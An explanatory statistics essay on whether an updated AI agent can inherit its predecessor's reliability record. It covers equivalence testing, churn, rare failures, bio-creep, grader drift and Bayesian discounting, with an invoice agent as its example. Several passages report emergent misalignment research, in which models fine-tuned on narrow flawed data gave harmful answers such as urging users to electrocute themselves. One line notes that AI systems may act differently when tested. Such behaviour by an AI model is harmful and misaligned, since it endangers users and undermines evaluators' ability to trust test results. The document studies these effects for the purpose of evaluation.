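To compare the two invoice agents' failure distributions, the company needs a margin for each kind of failure. Suppose it had set non-inferiority margins of 0.5 points for formatting errors, 0.2 for wrong amounts and 0.05 for payments to the wrong account. The table compares the log with these margins. Its intervals use a method by the statistician Robert Newcombe because the simple formula is unreliable when there are few failures.

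| Kind of failure | Change in rate (points) | 90% interval (points) | Margin (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting error | −0.55 | −0.84 to −0.10 | 0.50 | Passes |
| Wrong amount | +0.10 | −0.14 to +0.56 | 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Payment to the wrong account | +0.45 | +0.17 to +0.97 | 0.05 | Worse by more than the margin |

The earlier shuffling test, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.005, gave evidence that misdirected payments had increased, but not by how much. The interval indicates that the increase exceeds the margin, because even its lower end is more than three times the margin. The company should not let the updated version release payments without approval based on the old record, even though the overall rates are identical. This holds whether the model or the mix of suppliers caused the increase.

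If the agent must pass all three tests, one for each kind of failure, to keep its permissions, each test can stay at the 5% level. For the company to approve a bad agent, the agent would have to pass the test for a kind of failure where it is truly worse by more than the margin, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, requiring the agent to pass every test also makes more good agents fail. If an unchanged agent has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three. *AltRA-Test* notes the same effect for a model that has to pass in every group of annotators.

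The company needs a correction for multiple tests if passing any one of them is enough to drop some checks. It might drop its layout checks if the formatting test passes, and its checks on amounts if the test for wrong amounts passes. With three such tests, the chance of at least one wrong pass could be as high as 14%. Holm's method is a common correction, and Choi and colleagues used it for their twelve models. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/3, the second with 0.05/2 and the third with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. For the invoice agent, the formatting test passes easily. The p-value for wrong amounts is about 0.3, well above 0.025, so the procedure stops there. The company can drop its layout checks but has to keep the others.

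The company could also combine all failures into one score, weighted by severity. Singh (2026) points out in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that TOST works for any score with an upper and a lower limit, not only for success and failure. Suppose a formatting error costs the company 5 euros, a wrong amount 100 and a misdirected payment 2,000. The average cost per invoice is then about 1.24 euros for the old version and 10.31 for the updated one.

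But the weighted score depends heavily on a few events. The five misdirected payments account for 97% of the updated version's cost, and the 90% interval for the increase runs from about 2 to 17 euros per invoice. The score also lets improvements in one area offset losses in another. At these prices, an agent that avoided 400 formatting errors could misdirect one more payment with no change in its score. If the company considers some failures unacceptable at any price, it should keep a separate margin for them.

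### Churn

Even if every kind of failure occurs as often as before, the new version may fail on different tasks. *Churn* is the share of tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails. If the old agent fails on invoices 1 to 40 and the new one on invoices 41 to 80, each fails 40 times, but their results differ on 80 invoices.

Singh measured churn in compressed language models, which are a useful test case because their developers usually claim that they work as well as the originals. He collected 1,707 comparisons from public test results, each pairing an original model with a compressed copy on the same questions. The median difference in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median churn was 12.0%, about five times as much. The median ratio of churn to accuracy difference within each comparison was about four.

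In 145 of the comparisons, the two models had the same accuracy. In 128 of these, they still got different questions right. The most extreme case was a set of 198 geography questions. The compressed model failed on 34 questions that the original had answered correctly, and succeeded on 34 that the original had got wrong. Its developer could truthfully have reported "no change in accuracy" although about a third of the results had changed.

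Churn was even larger relative to the net difference when Singh compared two compressed copies of the same model. He compressed four models with two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested the copies on two benchmarks. In one of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the copies solved 74.28% and 73.70% of 1,000 school mathematics problems, a gap of 0.58 points. But 9.12% of the problems were solved only by the first copy and 8.54% only by the second, so the churn was 17.66%, about 30 times the gap. That was the highest ratio of the eight, and the median was about 13.

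Which method did better also depended on chance, because both methods use a small sample of text to adjust the compression. Singh repeated the experiment with five different samples, and in five of the eight combinations, changing the sample changed which method came out ahead.

High churn matters for inherited trust, even if the new version is no worse, because people learn where an agent tends to go wrong. If the old invoice agent often misread handwritten invoices, the staff may have started to check those more carefully. A new version with the same failure rate could read handwriting well but misread invoices in foreign currencies, which nobody checks as closely. More of its mistakes would then get through.

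Run-to-run variation causes some churn even without an update. The company can measure how much by running the updated version twice on the same invoices. Only churn well above that level suggests that the update changed which tasks fail.

### Testing both versions on the same tasks

Measuring churn requires a *paired* comparison, in which both versions do the same tasks. This also makes equivalence easier to establish. Tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail contribute nothing to the difference, so the only noise comes from the tasks on which they disagree. If $p_d$ is the churn, $n$ the number of tasks and the true difference is zero, the standard error is

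$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p_d}{n}}.$$

The invoice company can't run new invoices through the old agent, because the provider has retired its model. It can, however, run the 4,000 old invoices through the updated version in a test setting where no money moves, and compare the results with the log. Suppose the updated version also fails on 40 of them. The precision of the comparison depends on how many of these are the same invoices as before:

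| Failures in common | Invoices with different results | Churn | 90% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 | 20 | 0.5% | ±0.18 points |
| 10 of 40 | 60 | 1.5% | ±0.32 points |
| None | 80 | 2.0% | ±0.37 points |

All three intervals fit inside ±0.5 points, unlike the interval from the live log. In the last row, the improvement comes entirely from having 4,000 new results instead of 1,000. Pairing helps only if the versions tend to fail on the same invoices.

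Replaying the old invoices would also help show whether the new model or the new suppliers caused the rise in misdirected payments. But a pass would apply only to the old mix of invoices.

For this, the company needs a log that links each result to its invoice, not just totals. *The Deterministic Horizon* could not use paired tests for some comparisons because it kept individual results without linking them across conditions. The company also needs a copy of the agent's memory from before each task. Otherwise the updated version may already have the supplier's bank details on file, which would make the test easier than the original work.

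The people or programs that judge the results also have to apply the same standard to both versions. Singh found that changing how a scoring program extracted the final answer from a model's text raised the measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the text was the same. In the invoice example, stricter checking after the update could make the new version look worse even if it had not deteriorated.

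### How many tasks a test needs

Singh calculates the number of tasks for a paired equivalence test with the formula

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence when the true difference is at the margin, and $\beta$ is the chance of failing to establish equivalence when the true difference is zero. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 80% power, Singh uses $z_{1-\alpha} = 1.6449$ and $z_{1-\beta} = 0.8416$. For the two copies with 17.66% churn and a margin of ±2 points, this gives

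$$n = \frac{(1.6449+0.8416)^2 \times 0.1766}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}730,$$

compared with the 1,000 problems in the experiment.

The arithmetic is right, but the power term seems too small for a two-sided equivalence test. If the true difference is zero, chance can push the observed difference too far up or too far down, and either one makes the test fail. To keep the total risk at 20%, the tester can allow only 10% on each side. The usual approximation therefore uses $z_{1-\beta/2} = 1.2816$. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a neuroscience paper that also uses TOST, gives the formula in this form. With that term, the result is

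$$n = \frac{(1.6449+1.2816)^2 \times 0.1766}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}780.$$

Singh's appendix explains why the first term is one-sided but gives no reason for the choice of the second. With 2,730 problems, the test has a 20% chance of failing on each side, so its power is only about 60%. That sample size is right for a non-inferiority test, which can fail on only one side. Singh's other sample sizes come from the same formula, so they too need to be about 39% larger for an equivalence test with 80% power. After this correction, detecting a difference as large as the margin with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level takes slightly fewer items than certifying equivalence, not more, as Singh says.

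His main conclusions about sample size still hold. The number of items needed varies with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples it. It also depends more on churn than on how hard the tasks are. By his formula, at a margin of 2 points, GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, needs 749 items, while MMLU, an easier and broader set, needs 2,164, because the compressed models had much lower churn on GPQA. These figures are for a true difference of zero. If the two copies differed by 0.58 points, establishing equivalence within 2 points would take about 5,400 problems.

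By the same reasoning, the invoice company needs far fewer tasks if it tests only for non-inferiority. Suppose it uses the live logs, a margin of 0.5 points and two versions that both truly fail on 1% of tasks. For an 80% chance of passing, the updated version would need to do about 22,000 tasks for an equivalence test but only about 6,300 for a non-inferiority test. These numbers are high partly because the old log is fixed at 4,000 tasks, so uncertainty about the old version's failure rate takes up much of the margin. Replaying those 4,000 invoices would be much quicker. With churn of 0.5%, the updated version would be almost certain to pass even the equivalence test.

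Misdirected payments are much harder to test. With a margin of 0.05 points and no failures in common, even a paired non-inferiority test would need about 25,000 invoices.

### What developers report when they claim equivalence

Singh also examined how developers support their claims that compressed models work as well as the originals. He collected 17 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, and excluded one because the wording he had recorded did not appear in the source. None of the remaining 16 stated a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that the developers measured afterward, such as the share of the original accuracy that the compressed model kept.

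Most of the tests were probably large enough. Singh had enough information to estimate the required sample size for eleven of the claims, using a 2-point margin that he chose himself. Ten of those tests met the requirement. The exception, the original GPTQ paper, used 1,838 items when it needed an estimated 2,010, but it would have had enough if its churn had been slightly lower than he assumed. The larger power term should not change this count, because the other ten tests could all detect differences of one point or less. Singh does not say that any of the claims is false, and 16 sources are too few to represent the whole field.

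Medical researchers have made a related mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 reports published between 1992 and 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test found no significant difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set beforehand.

None of the 16 developers published individual results for the tasks their claims covered, although three published them for other tasks. Without those results, an outsider can't calculate churn or run a paired test, however many items the developer used. Singh recommends that developers state a margin in advance, run the paired test at that margin, report churn next to the net difference, compare the sample size with the number required, and publish the individual results. He intends this standard for comparisons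 between versions of a model as well. With a well-kept task log, a company that updates its own agent can meet every part of the standard except publication, provided it sets the margin before the new version starts work.

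## What a passed equivalence test leaves unknown

Suppose the invoice company installs another model, and this version passes a non-inferiority test on the overall failure rate. The company can be fairly confident that the agent fails at most slightly more often than before on the kinds of invoices in the test. It knows much less about very rare failures and about invoices unlike those in the test. The test also doesn't measure the combined effect of several updates, and its result depends on how accurately the failures were counted.

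### Failures too rare to show up

Suppose the new version misdirected no payments during the test. If its true rate of misdirected payments is $p$ and the tasks are independent, it has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of completing $n$ tasks without one. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we look for the $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

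For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent completes $n$ tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces this "rule of three" in the medical literature back to 1975. Drug researchers use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

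The old invoice agent misdirected 0.05% of payments. To confirm that the new version's rate is lower, the company needs $3/0.0005 = 6{,}000$ tasks without a misdirected payment, or about six months of work. One misdirected payment would raise the requirement to about 9,500 tasks. Even a version five times safer than the old one would have a 45% chance of misdirecting at least one payment in 6,000 tasks. The old version never met this standard either, since two misdirected payments in 4,000 tasks are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.16%.

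These figures assume that staff notice every misdirected payment. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no harmful events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. If staff notice only half of the misdirected payments, the company needs 12,000 tasks with no recorded misdirected payment.

The rule also applies to subgroups, where the limits are looser. If 5% of the 6,000 invoices come from new suppliers, the company has only 300 clean results for them, and up to 1% of their payments could still be misdirected.

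The company can run far fewer tests if it knows which invoices are risky. Suppose only invoices from new suppliers can lead to misdirected payments. The company could then test 300 of those invoices and none from known suppliers. If the test produced no misdirected payments, it would limit the rate to 1% for new suppliers, and therefore to 0.05% overall if they send 5% of the invoices. But the overall limit would depend on the company's assumption that payments to known suppliers are safe.

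### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two of them at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas. The center had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before its first serious accident. By the rule of three, 500 patients without an overdose are compatible with a risk of up to 0.6% per patient.

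In March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for an electron beam. She quickly corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. One part of the program then used the old entry while another used the new one, and nothing checked that they matched. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the treatment.

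Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error. Three weeks after the first accident, the same thing happened to another patient, who also died. The hospital's physicist then worked through the keystrokes with the operator and found that the error occurred only when someone edited the entries quickly. He had to practice before he could type fast enough to trigger it.

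Schäbe and Braband point out that this fault and another that led to the accidents had been in the software from the start. In the other fault, the program marked a setting by adding one to a counter. Occasionally the counter overflowed to zero, and the program skipped its safety checks. Both faults caused harm only under unusual conditions.

They also make a rough estimate of how much the machine had been used before the first overdose in June 1985. They assume 20 machine-years of use, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day, which gives 100,000 treatments. If half of these came before the overdose, and each is generously counted as an hour of operation, the total is only 50,000 hours, compared with the 300,000 that IEC 61508 requires for its lowest safety level.

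By the rule of three, 50,000 clean treatments would have put the overdose rate below about one in 17,000. On the same estimates, the next 50,000 treatments included six overdoses, or about one in 8,000. The numbers are too rough to prove much, but a rising rate would not be surprising. The rule assumes that conditions stay the same, but the operator in Tyler had become faster with practice.

### Tasks outside the test

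An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, and then the problem disappeared for months. Frank Borger, the physicist there, worked out that new students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Anyone who tested the machine with experienced staff would probably have found nothing wrong.

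An equivalence result applies to the operational profile of the tasks in the test. If only the proportions change, for instance because more invoices come from new suppliers, the company can adjust the result. But if the test included no invoices in foreign currencies, no adjustment will show how the agent handles them.

Research on *emergent misalignment* suggests that an equivalence test can miss harmful behavior if it skips tasks unrelated to the change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original discovery by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. The model then produced harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money, and arguments for wiping out humanity.

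Domingues and colleagues built a larger test of the effect. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen narrow datasets and compared the models before and after on 3,202 test items. The items cover eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and telling users what they want to hear. For each dataset, they left out test items from the same subject area, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as changed just for giving more of it. If $r_b$ is how often a model showed behavior $b$ before fine-tuning and $r'_b$ how often it did so afterward, the shift is

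$$\Delta_b = \frac{r'_b - r_b}{1 - r_b}.$$

A model that went from 20% to 60% would have a shift of 0.5, because it got worse by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. Averaged over all datasets and behaviors, the shifts ranged from 0.001 for one Qwen model to 0.565 for a Ministral model. Both extremes are hard to interpret. The Qwen model has an unusual architecture, and the training method may have had little effect on it. The Ministral model also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have come from lower competence. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

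Fine-tuned models with the same overall score had often changed in different ways. Most researchers use eight questions from the original study and report the share of bad answers. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts on at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20. The models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, but their shift toward discrimination averaged 0.18. On a smaller scale, the two invoice agents also differ despite having the same 1.0% failure rate.

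For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models hardly changed. This is reassuring for a company that fine-tunes its agent on correctly paid invoices, but less so if the training examples contain many mistakes, because ordinary wrong advice can also cause the effect. Other researchers have produced it with data that looked harmless, such as unusual tastes in art or music.

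The effect is also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behavior seemed to reverse the damage almost immediately, but much of this reversal depended on differences in the length of the training responses. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make the models misbehave and recover repeatedly. A company therefore can't tell from a short description of an update how far the effects will spread, so its tests should include some tasks that the update was not supposed to affect.

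AI systems may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

### Small losses that add up

Equivalence within a margin is not transitive. If each of $k$ updates is equivalent to the version before it within a margin of $m$, the gap between the first version and the last may still be almost $km$.

Suppose the company uses a margin of one percentage point and makes five updates, each of which raises the true failure rate by half a point. With about 6,000 tasks from each version, the first update has an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test. If all five pass, the failure rate rises from 1.0% to 3.5%, which at 1,000 invoices a month means 35 failures instead of 10.

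Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it in medical software that its makers keep updating. They count an update as acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. That is stricter than non-inferiority alone, but losses can still build up. An update to the invoice agent could slightly reduce formatting errors but increase misdirected payments by almost the full margin, and the next update could do the same.

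They compare two simple policies. One requires every update to be acceptable compared with the version currently in use, and the other requires it to be acceptable compared with the first approved version. Using the first approved version as a fixed baseline would stop the invoice company's decline early. Its second update would be a full point worse than the original, which is exactly at the margin, so it would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

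A fixed baseline also has disadvantages. If an update cuts the failure rate from 1.0% to 0.2%, a later update could raise it to 1.5% and still pass the test against the original version. The company could avoid this by also comparing each new version with the best one so far. The company also has to keep the original version's results, since it may no longer be able to run that version.

A more serious problem is that the risk of passing a bad update grows with the number of updates tried. If the company tries 20 updates that are all exactly at the margin, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Feng and colleagues therefore say that neither simple policy guarantees a limit on errors. In their simulations, performance regularly deteriorated under policies without such a guarantee.

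They designed two other policies that limit wrong approvals over the whole series of updates. Both use alpha-investing, in which the tester has a budget for errors and uses part of it on each test. In the simulations, these policies controlled the deterioration and still approved most of the useful updates that the simpler policies would have approved. But Feng and colleagues assumed that the patients and the data source stay the same over time, and they tested each update on newly collected data. If the company reused its 4,000 old invoices for every test, its engineers might gradually adjust the instructions until the agent did well on those particular invoices.

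### A changed grader

This company's staff decide which tasks have failed, but many companies use a language model instead. If the provider updates that model, the measured failure rate can stay the same even though the agent has got worse. For example, if the agent's true failure rate rises from 1.0% to 1.5% and the updated model misses a third of the failures that the old one would have caught, the recorded rate is still 1.0%.

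*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* measured what happens when only the grader changes. It compared the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave the same set of machine learning research proposals. The results contradicted the common assumption that newer graders are stricter. The paper also measured how many of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Some would have changed even if the same version had graded everything twice, so the last column shows how much additional change the update caused.

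| Grader update | Change in average score on the main set | Share of the top 30% replaced | Increase over repeat grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The new Gemma grader was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. These changes largely canceled out in the average, and adding or subtracting a constant would not correct them. The new Mistral grader gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so someone reading only the comments might not have noticed that the scores had become useless. The same version could still tell good code from bad.

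A grader like that is particularly dangerous in an equivalence test because, if it gives nearly every output the same score, almost any two versions of an agent will pass.

The researchers propose checking a new grader with about 200 grading calls on a small set of examples before relying on it. If more than half the scores are identical, or the grader barely separates good examples from flawed ones, the company should not use it. If the ranking has changed more than repeat grading would explain, the company should regrade everything or keep the old version. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, the company can recalibrate them.

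The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing some of their results, but then applied them unchanged to two more pairs of graders. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the small check correctly indicated that the new version was stricter and needed recalibration. But it underestimated how often the two versions put a proposal on opposite sides of the cutoff, which happened for 12.5% of the small set and 33% of the larger one.

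All this concerns research proposals, and grading whether a payment reached the right account is more clear-cut. Still, the invoice company should have the same grader judge the outputs of both versions, and should mix in some payments it knows are wrong to check that the grader still notices them.

### How far a change can reach

Knowing what changed helps the company decide what else to test. If the only change is a new form-layout tool that can't affect account numbers, the company doesn't need to run another 6,000 tasks to check for misdirected payments. But a new model can affect every decision the old model made, so the company has to treat all of those decisions as untested.

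Fine-tuning lies in between. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that its effects are easier to predict with access to the original model and the training data. They fine-tuned six models on bad advice or insecure code, in twelve combinations, and tested them on 822 questions from real users. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each question was to the training data in the model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with only −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

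The figure of −0.73 is for the internal layer that gave the best predictions, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its scores on particular questions afterward.

How close two tasks are can depend on their format as well as their subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same training content in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into computer code, the share of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. A company with access to the model could use such distances to choose which unrelated tasks to test first. With a closed model, it usually has neither the weights nor the training data, so it can't narrow the search this way.

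Components can also limit the harm from a failure that no test has found. A software fault in the Therac-20 was only a nuisance that blew fuses, because independent circuits monitored the electron beam and kept it from turning on when something was wrong. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25, which relied largely on software for its safety. Leveson and Turner criticize the common assumption that reused software is safe because it has been used extensively, and argue that safety is a property of the whole system. Comparing the two machines' components would have shown that the Therac-25 lacked the circuits, even if both machines had performed equally well in every test.

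## Calculating how much of the old record a new version inherits

The invoice company has 4,000 results from the old version of its agent and 1,000 from the updated one. To estimate how often the updated version sends money to the wrong account, the company can count the old results in full, give them less weight, or ignore them. The highest of the three estimates is almost four times the lowest.

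### Three ways to count the old results

*Trust Calibration*, an online guide to turning track records into estimates of reliability, uses the *Beta distribution*, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. The distribution has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its average is $a/(a+b)$. The company can start with $a = b = 1$, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each misdirected payment adds 1 to $a$, and each task without one adds 1 to $b$.

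The old version misdirected 2 payments and the updated version 5. If the company gives each old result a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, its estimate for the updated version is

$$\frac{1 + 2w + 5}{2 + 4000w + 1000}.$$

| Policy | Weight $w$ | Estimated rate | Rate is 95% likely to be below | Misdirected payments expected per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole record | 1 | 0.16% | 0.26% | 1.6 |
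| Count it at one tenth | 0.1 | 0.44% | 0.77% | 4.4 |
| Discard it | 0 | 0.60% | 1.05% | 6.0 |

Keeping the whole record gives the lowest estimate of the failure rate and the narrowest range. But the company already has good evidence that the rate has changed, so an average over both versions doesn't describe either one. Counting the old record at one tenth reduces this problem by shrinking the record to 400 tasks, though its low failure rate still pulls the estimate down. A discount makes sense if old results are less informative than new ones, but it doesn't correct for old results that are too favorable.

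Discarding the old record delays the approval of a new version that is reliable. Suppose the company installs another successor and will let it pay suppliers unsupervised once its estimated rate of misdirected payments is no more than 0.1%. If the successor misdirects no payments, it needs 998 tasks to qualify without the old record, 798 if the old record counts at one tenth of its weight, and none if it counts in full.

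All three policies have supporters. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that earlier evidence about an agent should expire whenever its provider changes the model behind the same name. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of eight transitions between releases of open chat models, concludes that nobody should assume a trust score applies to a later release without measuring again. One participant in a forum discussion of *ERC-8259*, a draft registry for AI agents, suggests that an upgraded model should inherit part of its predecessor's reputation. An operator who changes nothing in the log after an update keeps the whole record by default.

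### Choosing a discount

Statisticians call this way of discounting old data a *power prior*. Ibrahim and Chen proposed it in 2000. As *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) explains, the method raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(\theta) \propto L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown rate, $D_0$ the old data, $\pi_0$ the belief about $\theta$ before any data, and $a_0$ the discount. For a Beta distribution, this gives the same result as multiplying the old counts by $w$. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) covers such methods for "borrowing" data from earlier trials.

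The developer of casehub-ledger, a program that keeps trust scores for AI agents as Beta distributions, decided in 2026 that a discount was a bad idea for agents. According to *trust without ceremony*, an agent with no record starts with $a = b = 1$, which is a score of 50%.

The program attaches the score to a name made up of the model family, the agent's role and a version number. For example, a code reviewer called Tarkus that runs on Claude is "claude:tarkus-reviewer@v1". The program can also store a fingerprint of the configuration, but a change in the fingerprint doesn't affect the score. The operator moves from v1 to v2 only after deciding that the agent should have to earn its reputation again. The developer thinks a completely new role, new powers to make decisions or much looser constraints justify a new version, but reworded instructions, new examples and updated memory don't.

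Version 2 then starts at 50%. The developer considered letting it keep a fraction of the old score, but operators would then have had to judge both whether the change was big enough to matter and how much of the score to carry over. He saw no objective basis for choosing that fraction. Operators who want to give version 2 a head start can enter artificial records, which stay visible in the log. The developer later added a way to import a score that an agent earned in another deployment.

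He is right that one tenth is arbitrary. With a weight of 0.3, the estimate for the invoice agent would be 0.30% instead of 0.44%, and nothing in the log determines which weight is correct. But a reset also sets a weight, of zero, and keeping the same version number sets it to one. Operators limited to those two options still have to judge how much of the old record applies, but can only choose all or none of it.

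The company also needs a way to answer the question about earning a reputation. The invoice agent has a new model but the same role, powers and constraints, so none of the developer's reasons for a reset clearly applies. If the new model comes from the same family, the company could reasonably keep v1 and arrive at 0.16%. The program would limit the damage because, according to *scoped trust*, it keeps a separate distribution for each of an agent's capabilities. If the company recorded layout and payment as different capabilities, neat forms would not raise the agent's score for paying the right account.

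Statisticians have tried to make the weight less arbitrary by deriving it from the data. *From priors to performance* (2026) contrasts a fixed discount with "dynamic" discounts, which depend on how well the old and new results agree. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter* derives the best weight under one standard measure of prediction error. That weight is 1 when the old data are fully compatible with the new.

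These methods compare new data with old, but little new data is available just after an update. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) warns that an unusual new sample can distort how much weight the old data get. If the updated invoice agent misdirects 0.5% of payments, it has a 37% chance of misdirecting none of its first 200. In that case, its record would look much like the old one, and the method could give the old results too much weight.

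### Deriving the discount from stated beliefs

*Conservative Bayesian inference* removes the need to choose a weight. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a complete *prior distribution*, the probability assigned to every possible failure rate before seeing the evidence. Few people can justify such a distribution in detail. In the conservative method, assessors state only what they can defend, for example that they are 95% sure the old agent misdirects at most 0.16% of payments. The calculation then updates every prior that fits this statement with the evidence and gives the least favorable result.

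If the claim is about the average failure rate, the least favorable prior usually puts the remaining 5% of belief on a rate low enough to remain plausible after the tests but high enough to raise the average. It doesn't put that 5% on an agent that fails every time, because a single success would rule that out. After $n$ tasks without a failure, the rate in the prior exceeds the worst-case average the method reports by about $1/n$.

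*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied the method to road tests of self-driving cars and allowed for some failures, since AI systems fail in use. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved a more general case for a single system. They show that the answer approaches the ordinary Beta calculation as the assessor states increasingly detailed beliefs. They also stress that an assessment is conservative only for a particular claim, because the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. The usual calculation assumes that failures are independent, and they report that even small departures from this assumption can matter a great deal. An invoice agent with one wrong account number in its memory would violate that assumption.

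### The belief that the new version is no worse

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to two versions. Its typical case is a nuclear plant that replaces its emergency shutdown software with a version that engineers think is better, while the task and surroundings stay the same.

Let $x$ be the old version's unknown failure rate and $y$ the new version's. The assessor states a confidence $c$ that the new version is no worse:

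$$P(y \le x) = c.$$

The assessor also states some beliefs about $x$, based on the old version's record. The new version then completes $n$ tasks without a failure. Littlewood and colleagues search every joint distribution $F$ of $x$ and $y$ that fits these statements for the one with the highest expected failure rate:

$$\max_F\; \frac{\int y\,(1-y)^n\,dF(x,y)}{\int (1-y)^n\,dF(x,y)}.$$

The worst-case estimate is very pessimistic before the new version has done any work. Suppose the assessor knows that the old version fails on 0.1% of tasks and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure rate is then about 10%, because the remaining 10% of the probability could fall on a version that always fails. A few successes rule out such a version. In another example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old rate is at most 0.1% and 90% sure that the new version is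 no worse. The worst case is 11% with no tests, 0.51% after 10 tasks without a failure and 0.104% after 1,000.

After that the worst case hardly moves, because it can't fall below 0.1%. "No worse" allows the new version to be exactly as good as the old one, and "at most 0.1%" allows the old one to fail at exactly that rate. A million clean tasks would not contradict either statement, even if they were strong evidence that the software was much better. To get a lower figure, the assessor has to say how likely it is that the old version was much better than the bound. If the assessor in the example is also 50% sure that the old software contains no faults, the worst case after 10,000 clean tasks falls to 0.0037%.

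The company can't hold that belief about the old invoice agent, which has misdirected two payments. But it can replace its bound with the full Beta distribution supported by the old log, with $a = 3$ and $b = 3{,}999$. The table applies the formulas of Littlewood and colleagues to an imagined successor that has not misdirected a payment. Both conservative columns assume 90% confidence that the successor is no worse than the old agent.

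| Clean tasks by the successor | Keep the whole record | Count it at one tenth | Discard it | "No worse", with a 95% bound of 0.16% on the old rate | "No worse", with the full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07% | 0.24% | 0.98% | 0.22% | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.04% |

After both 100 and 1,000 tasks, using the full distribution gives the same result as counting the old record at slightly less than a third of its weight. This partly answers the objection that a discount has no objective basis. The company still has to judge whether the new version is likely to be worse, but people can argue about that with evidence, and the judgment determines the size of the discount.

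The judgment matters a lot. If the company were only 50% confident, the worst case after 1,000 clean tasks would be 0.13%, higher than the estimate from discarding the record. The conservative results are also too pessimistic after 10,000 clean tasks, when the company could rely on the successor's own record.

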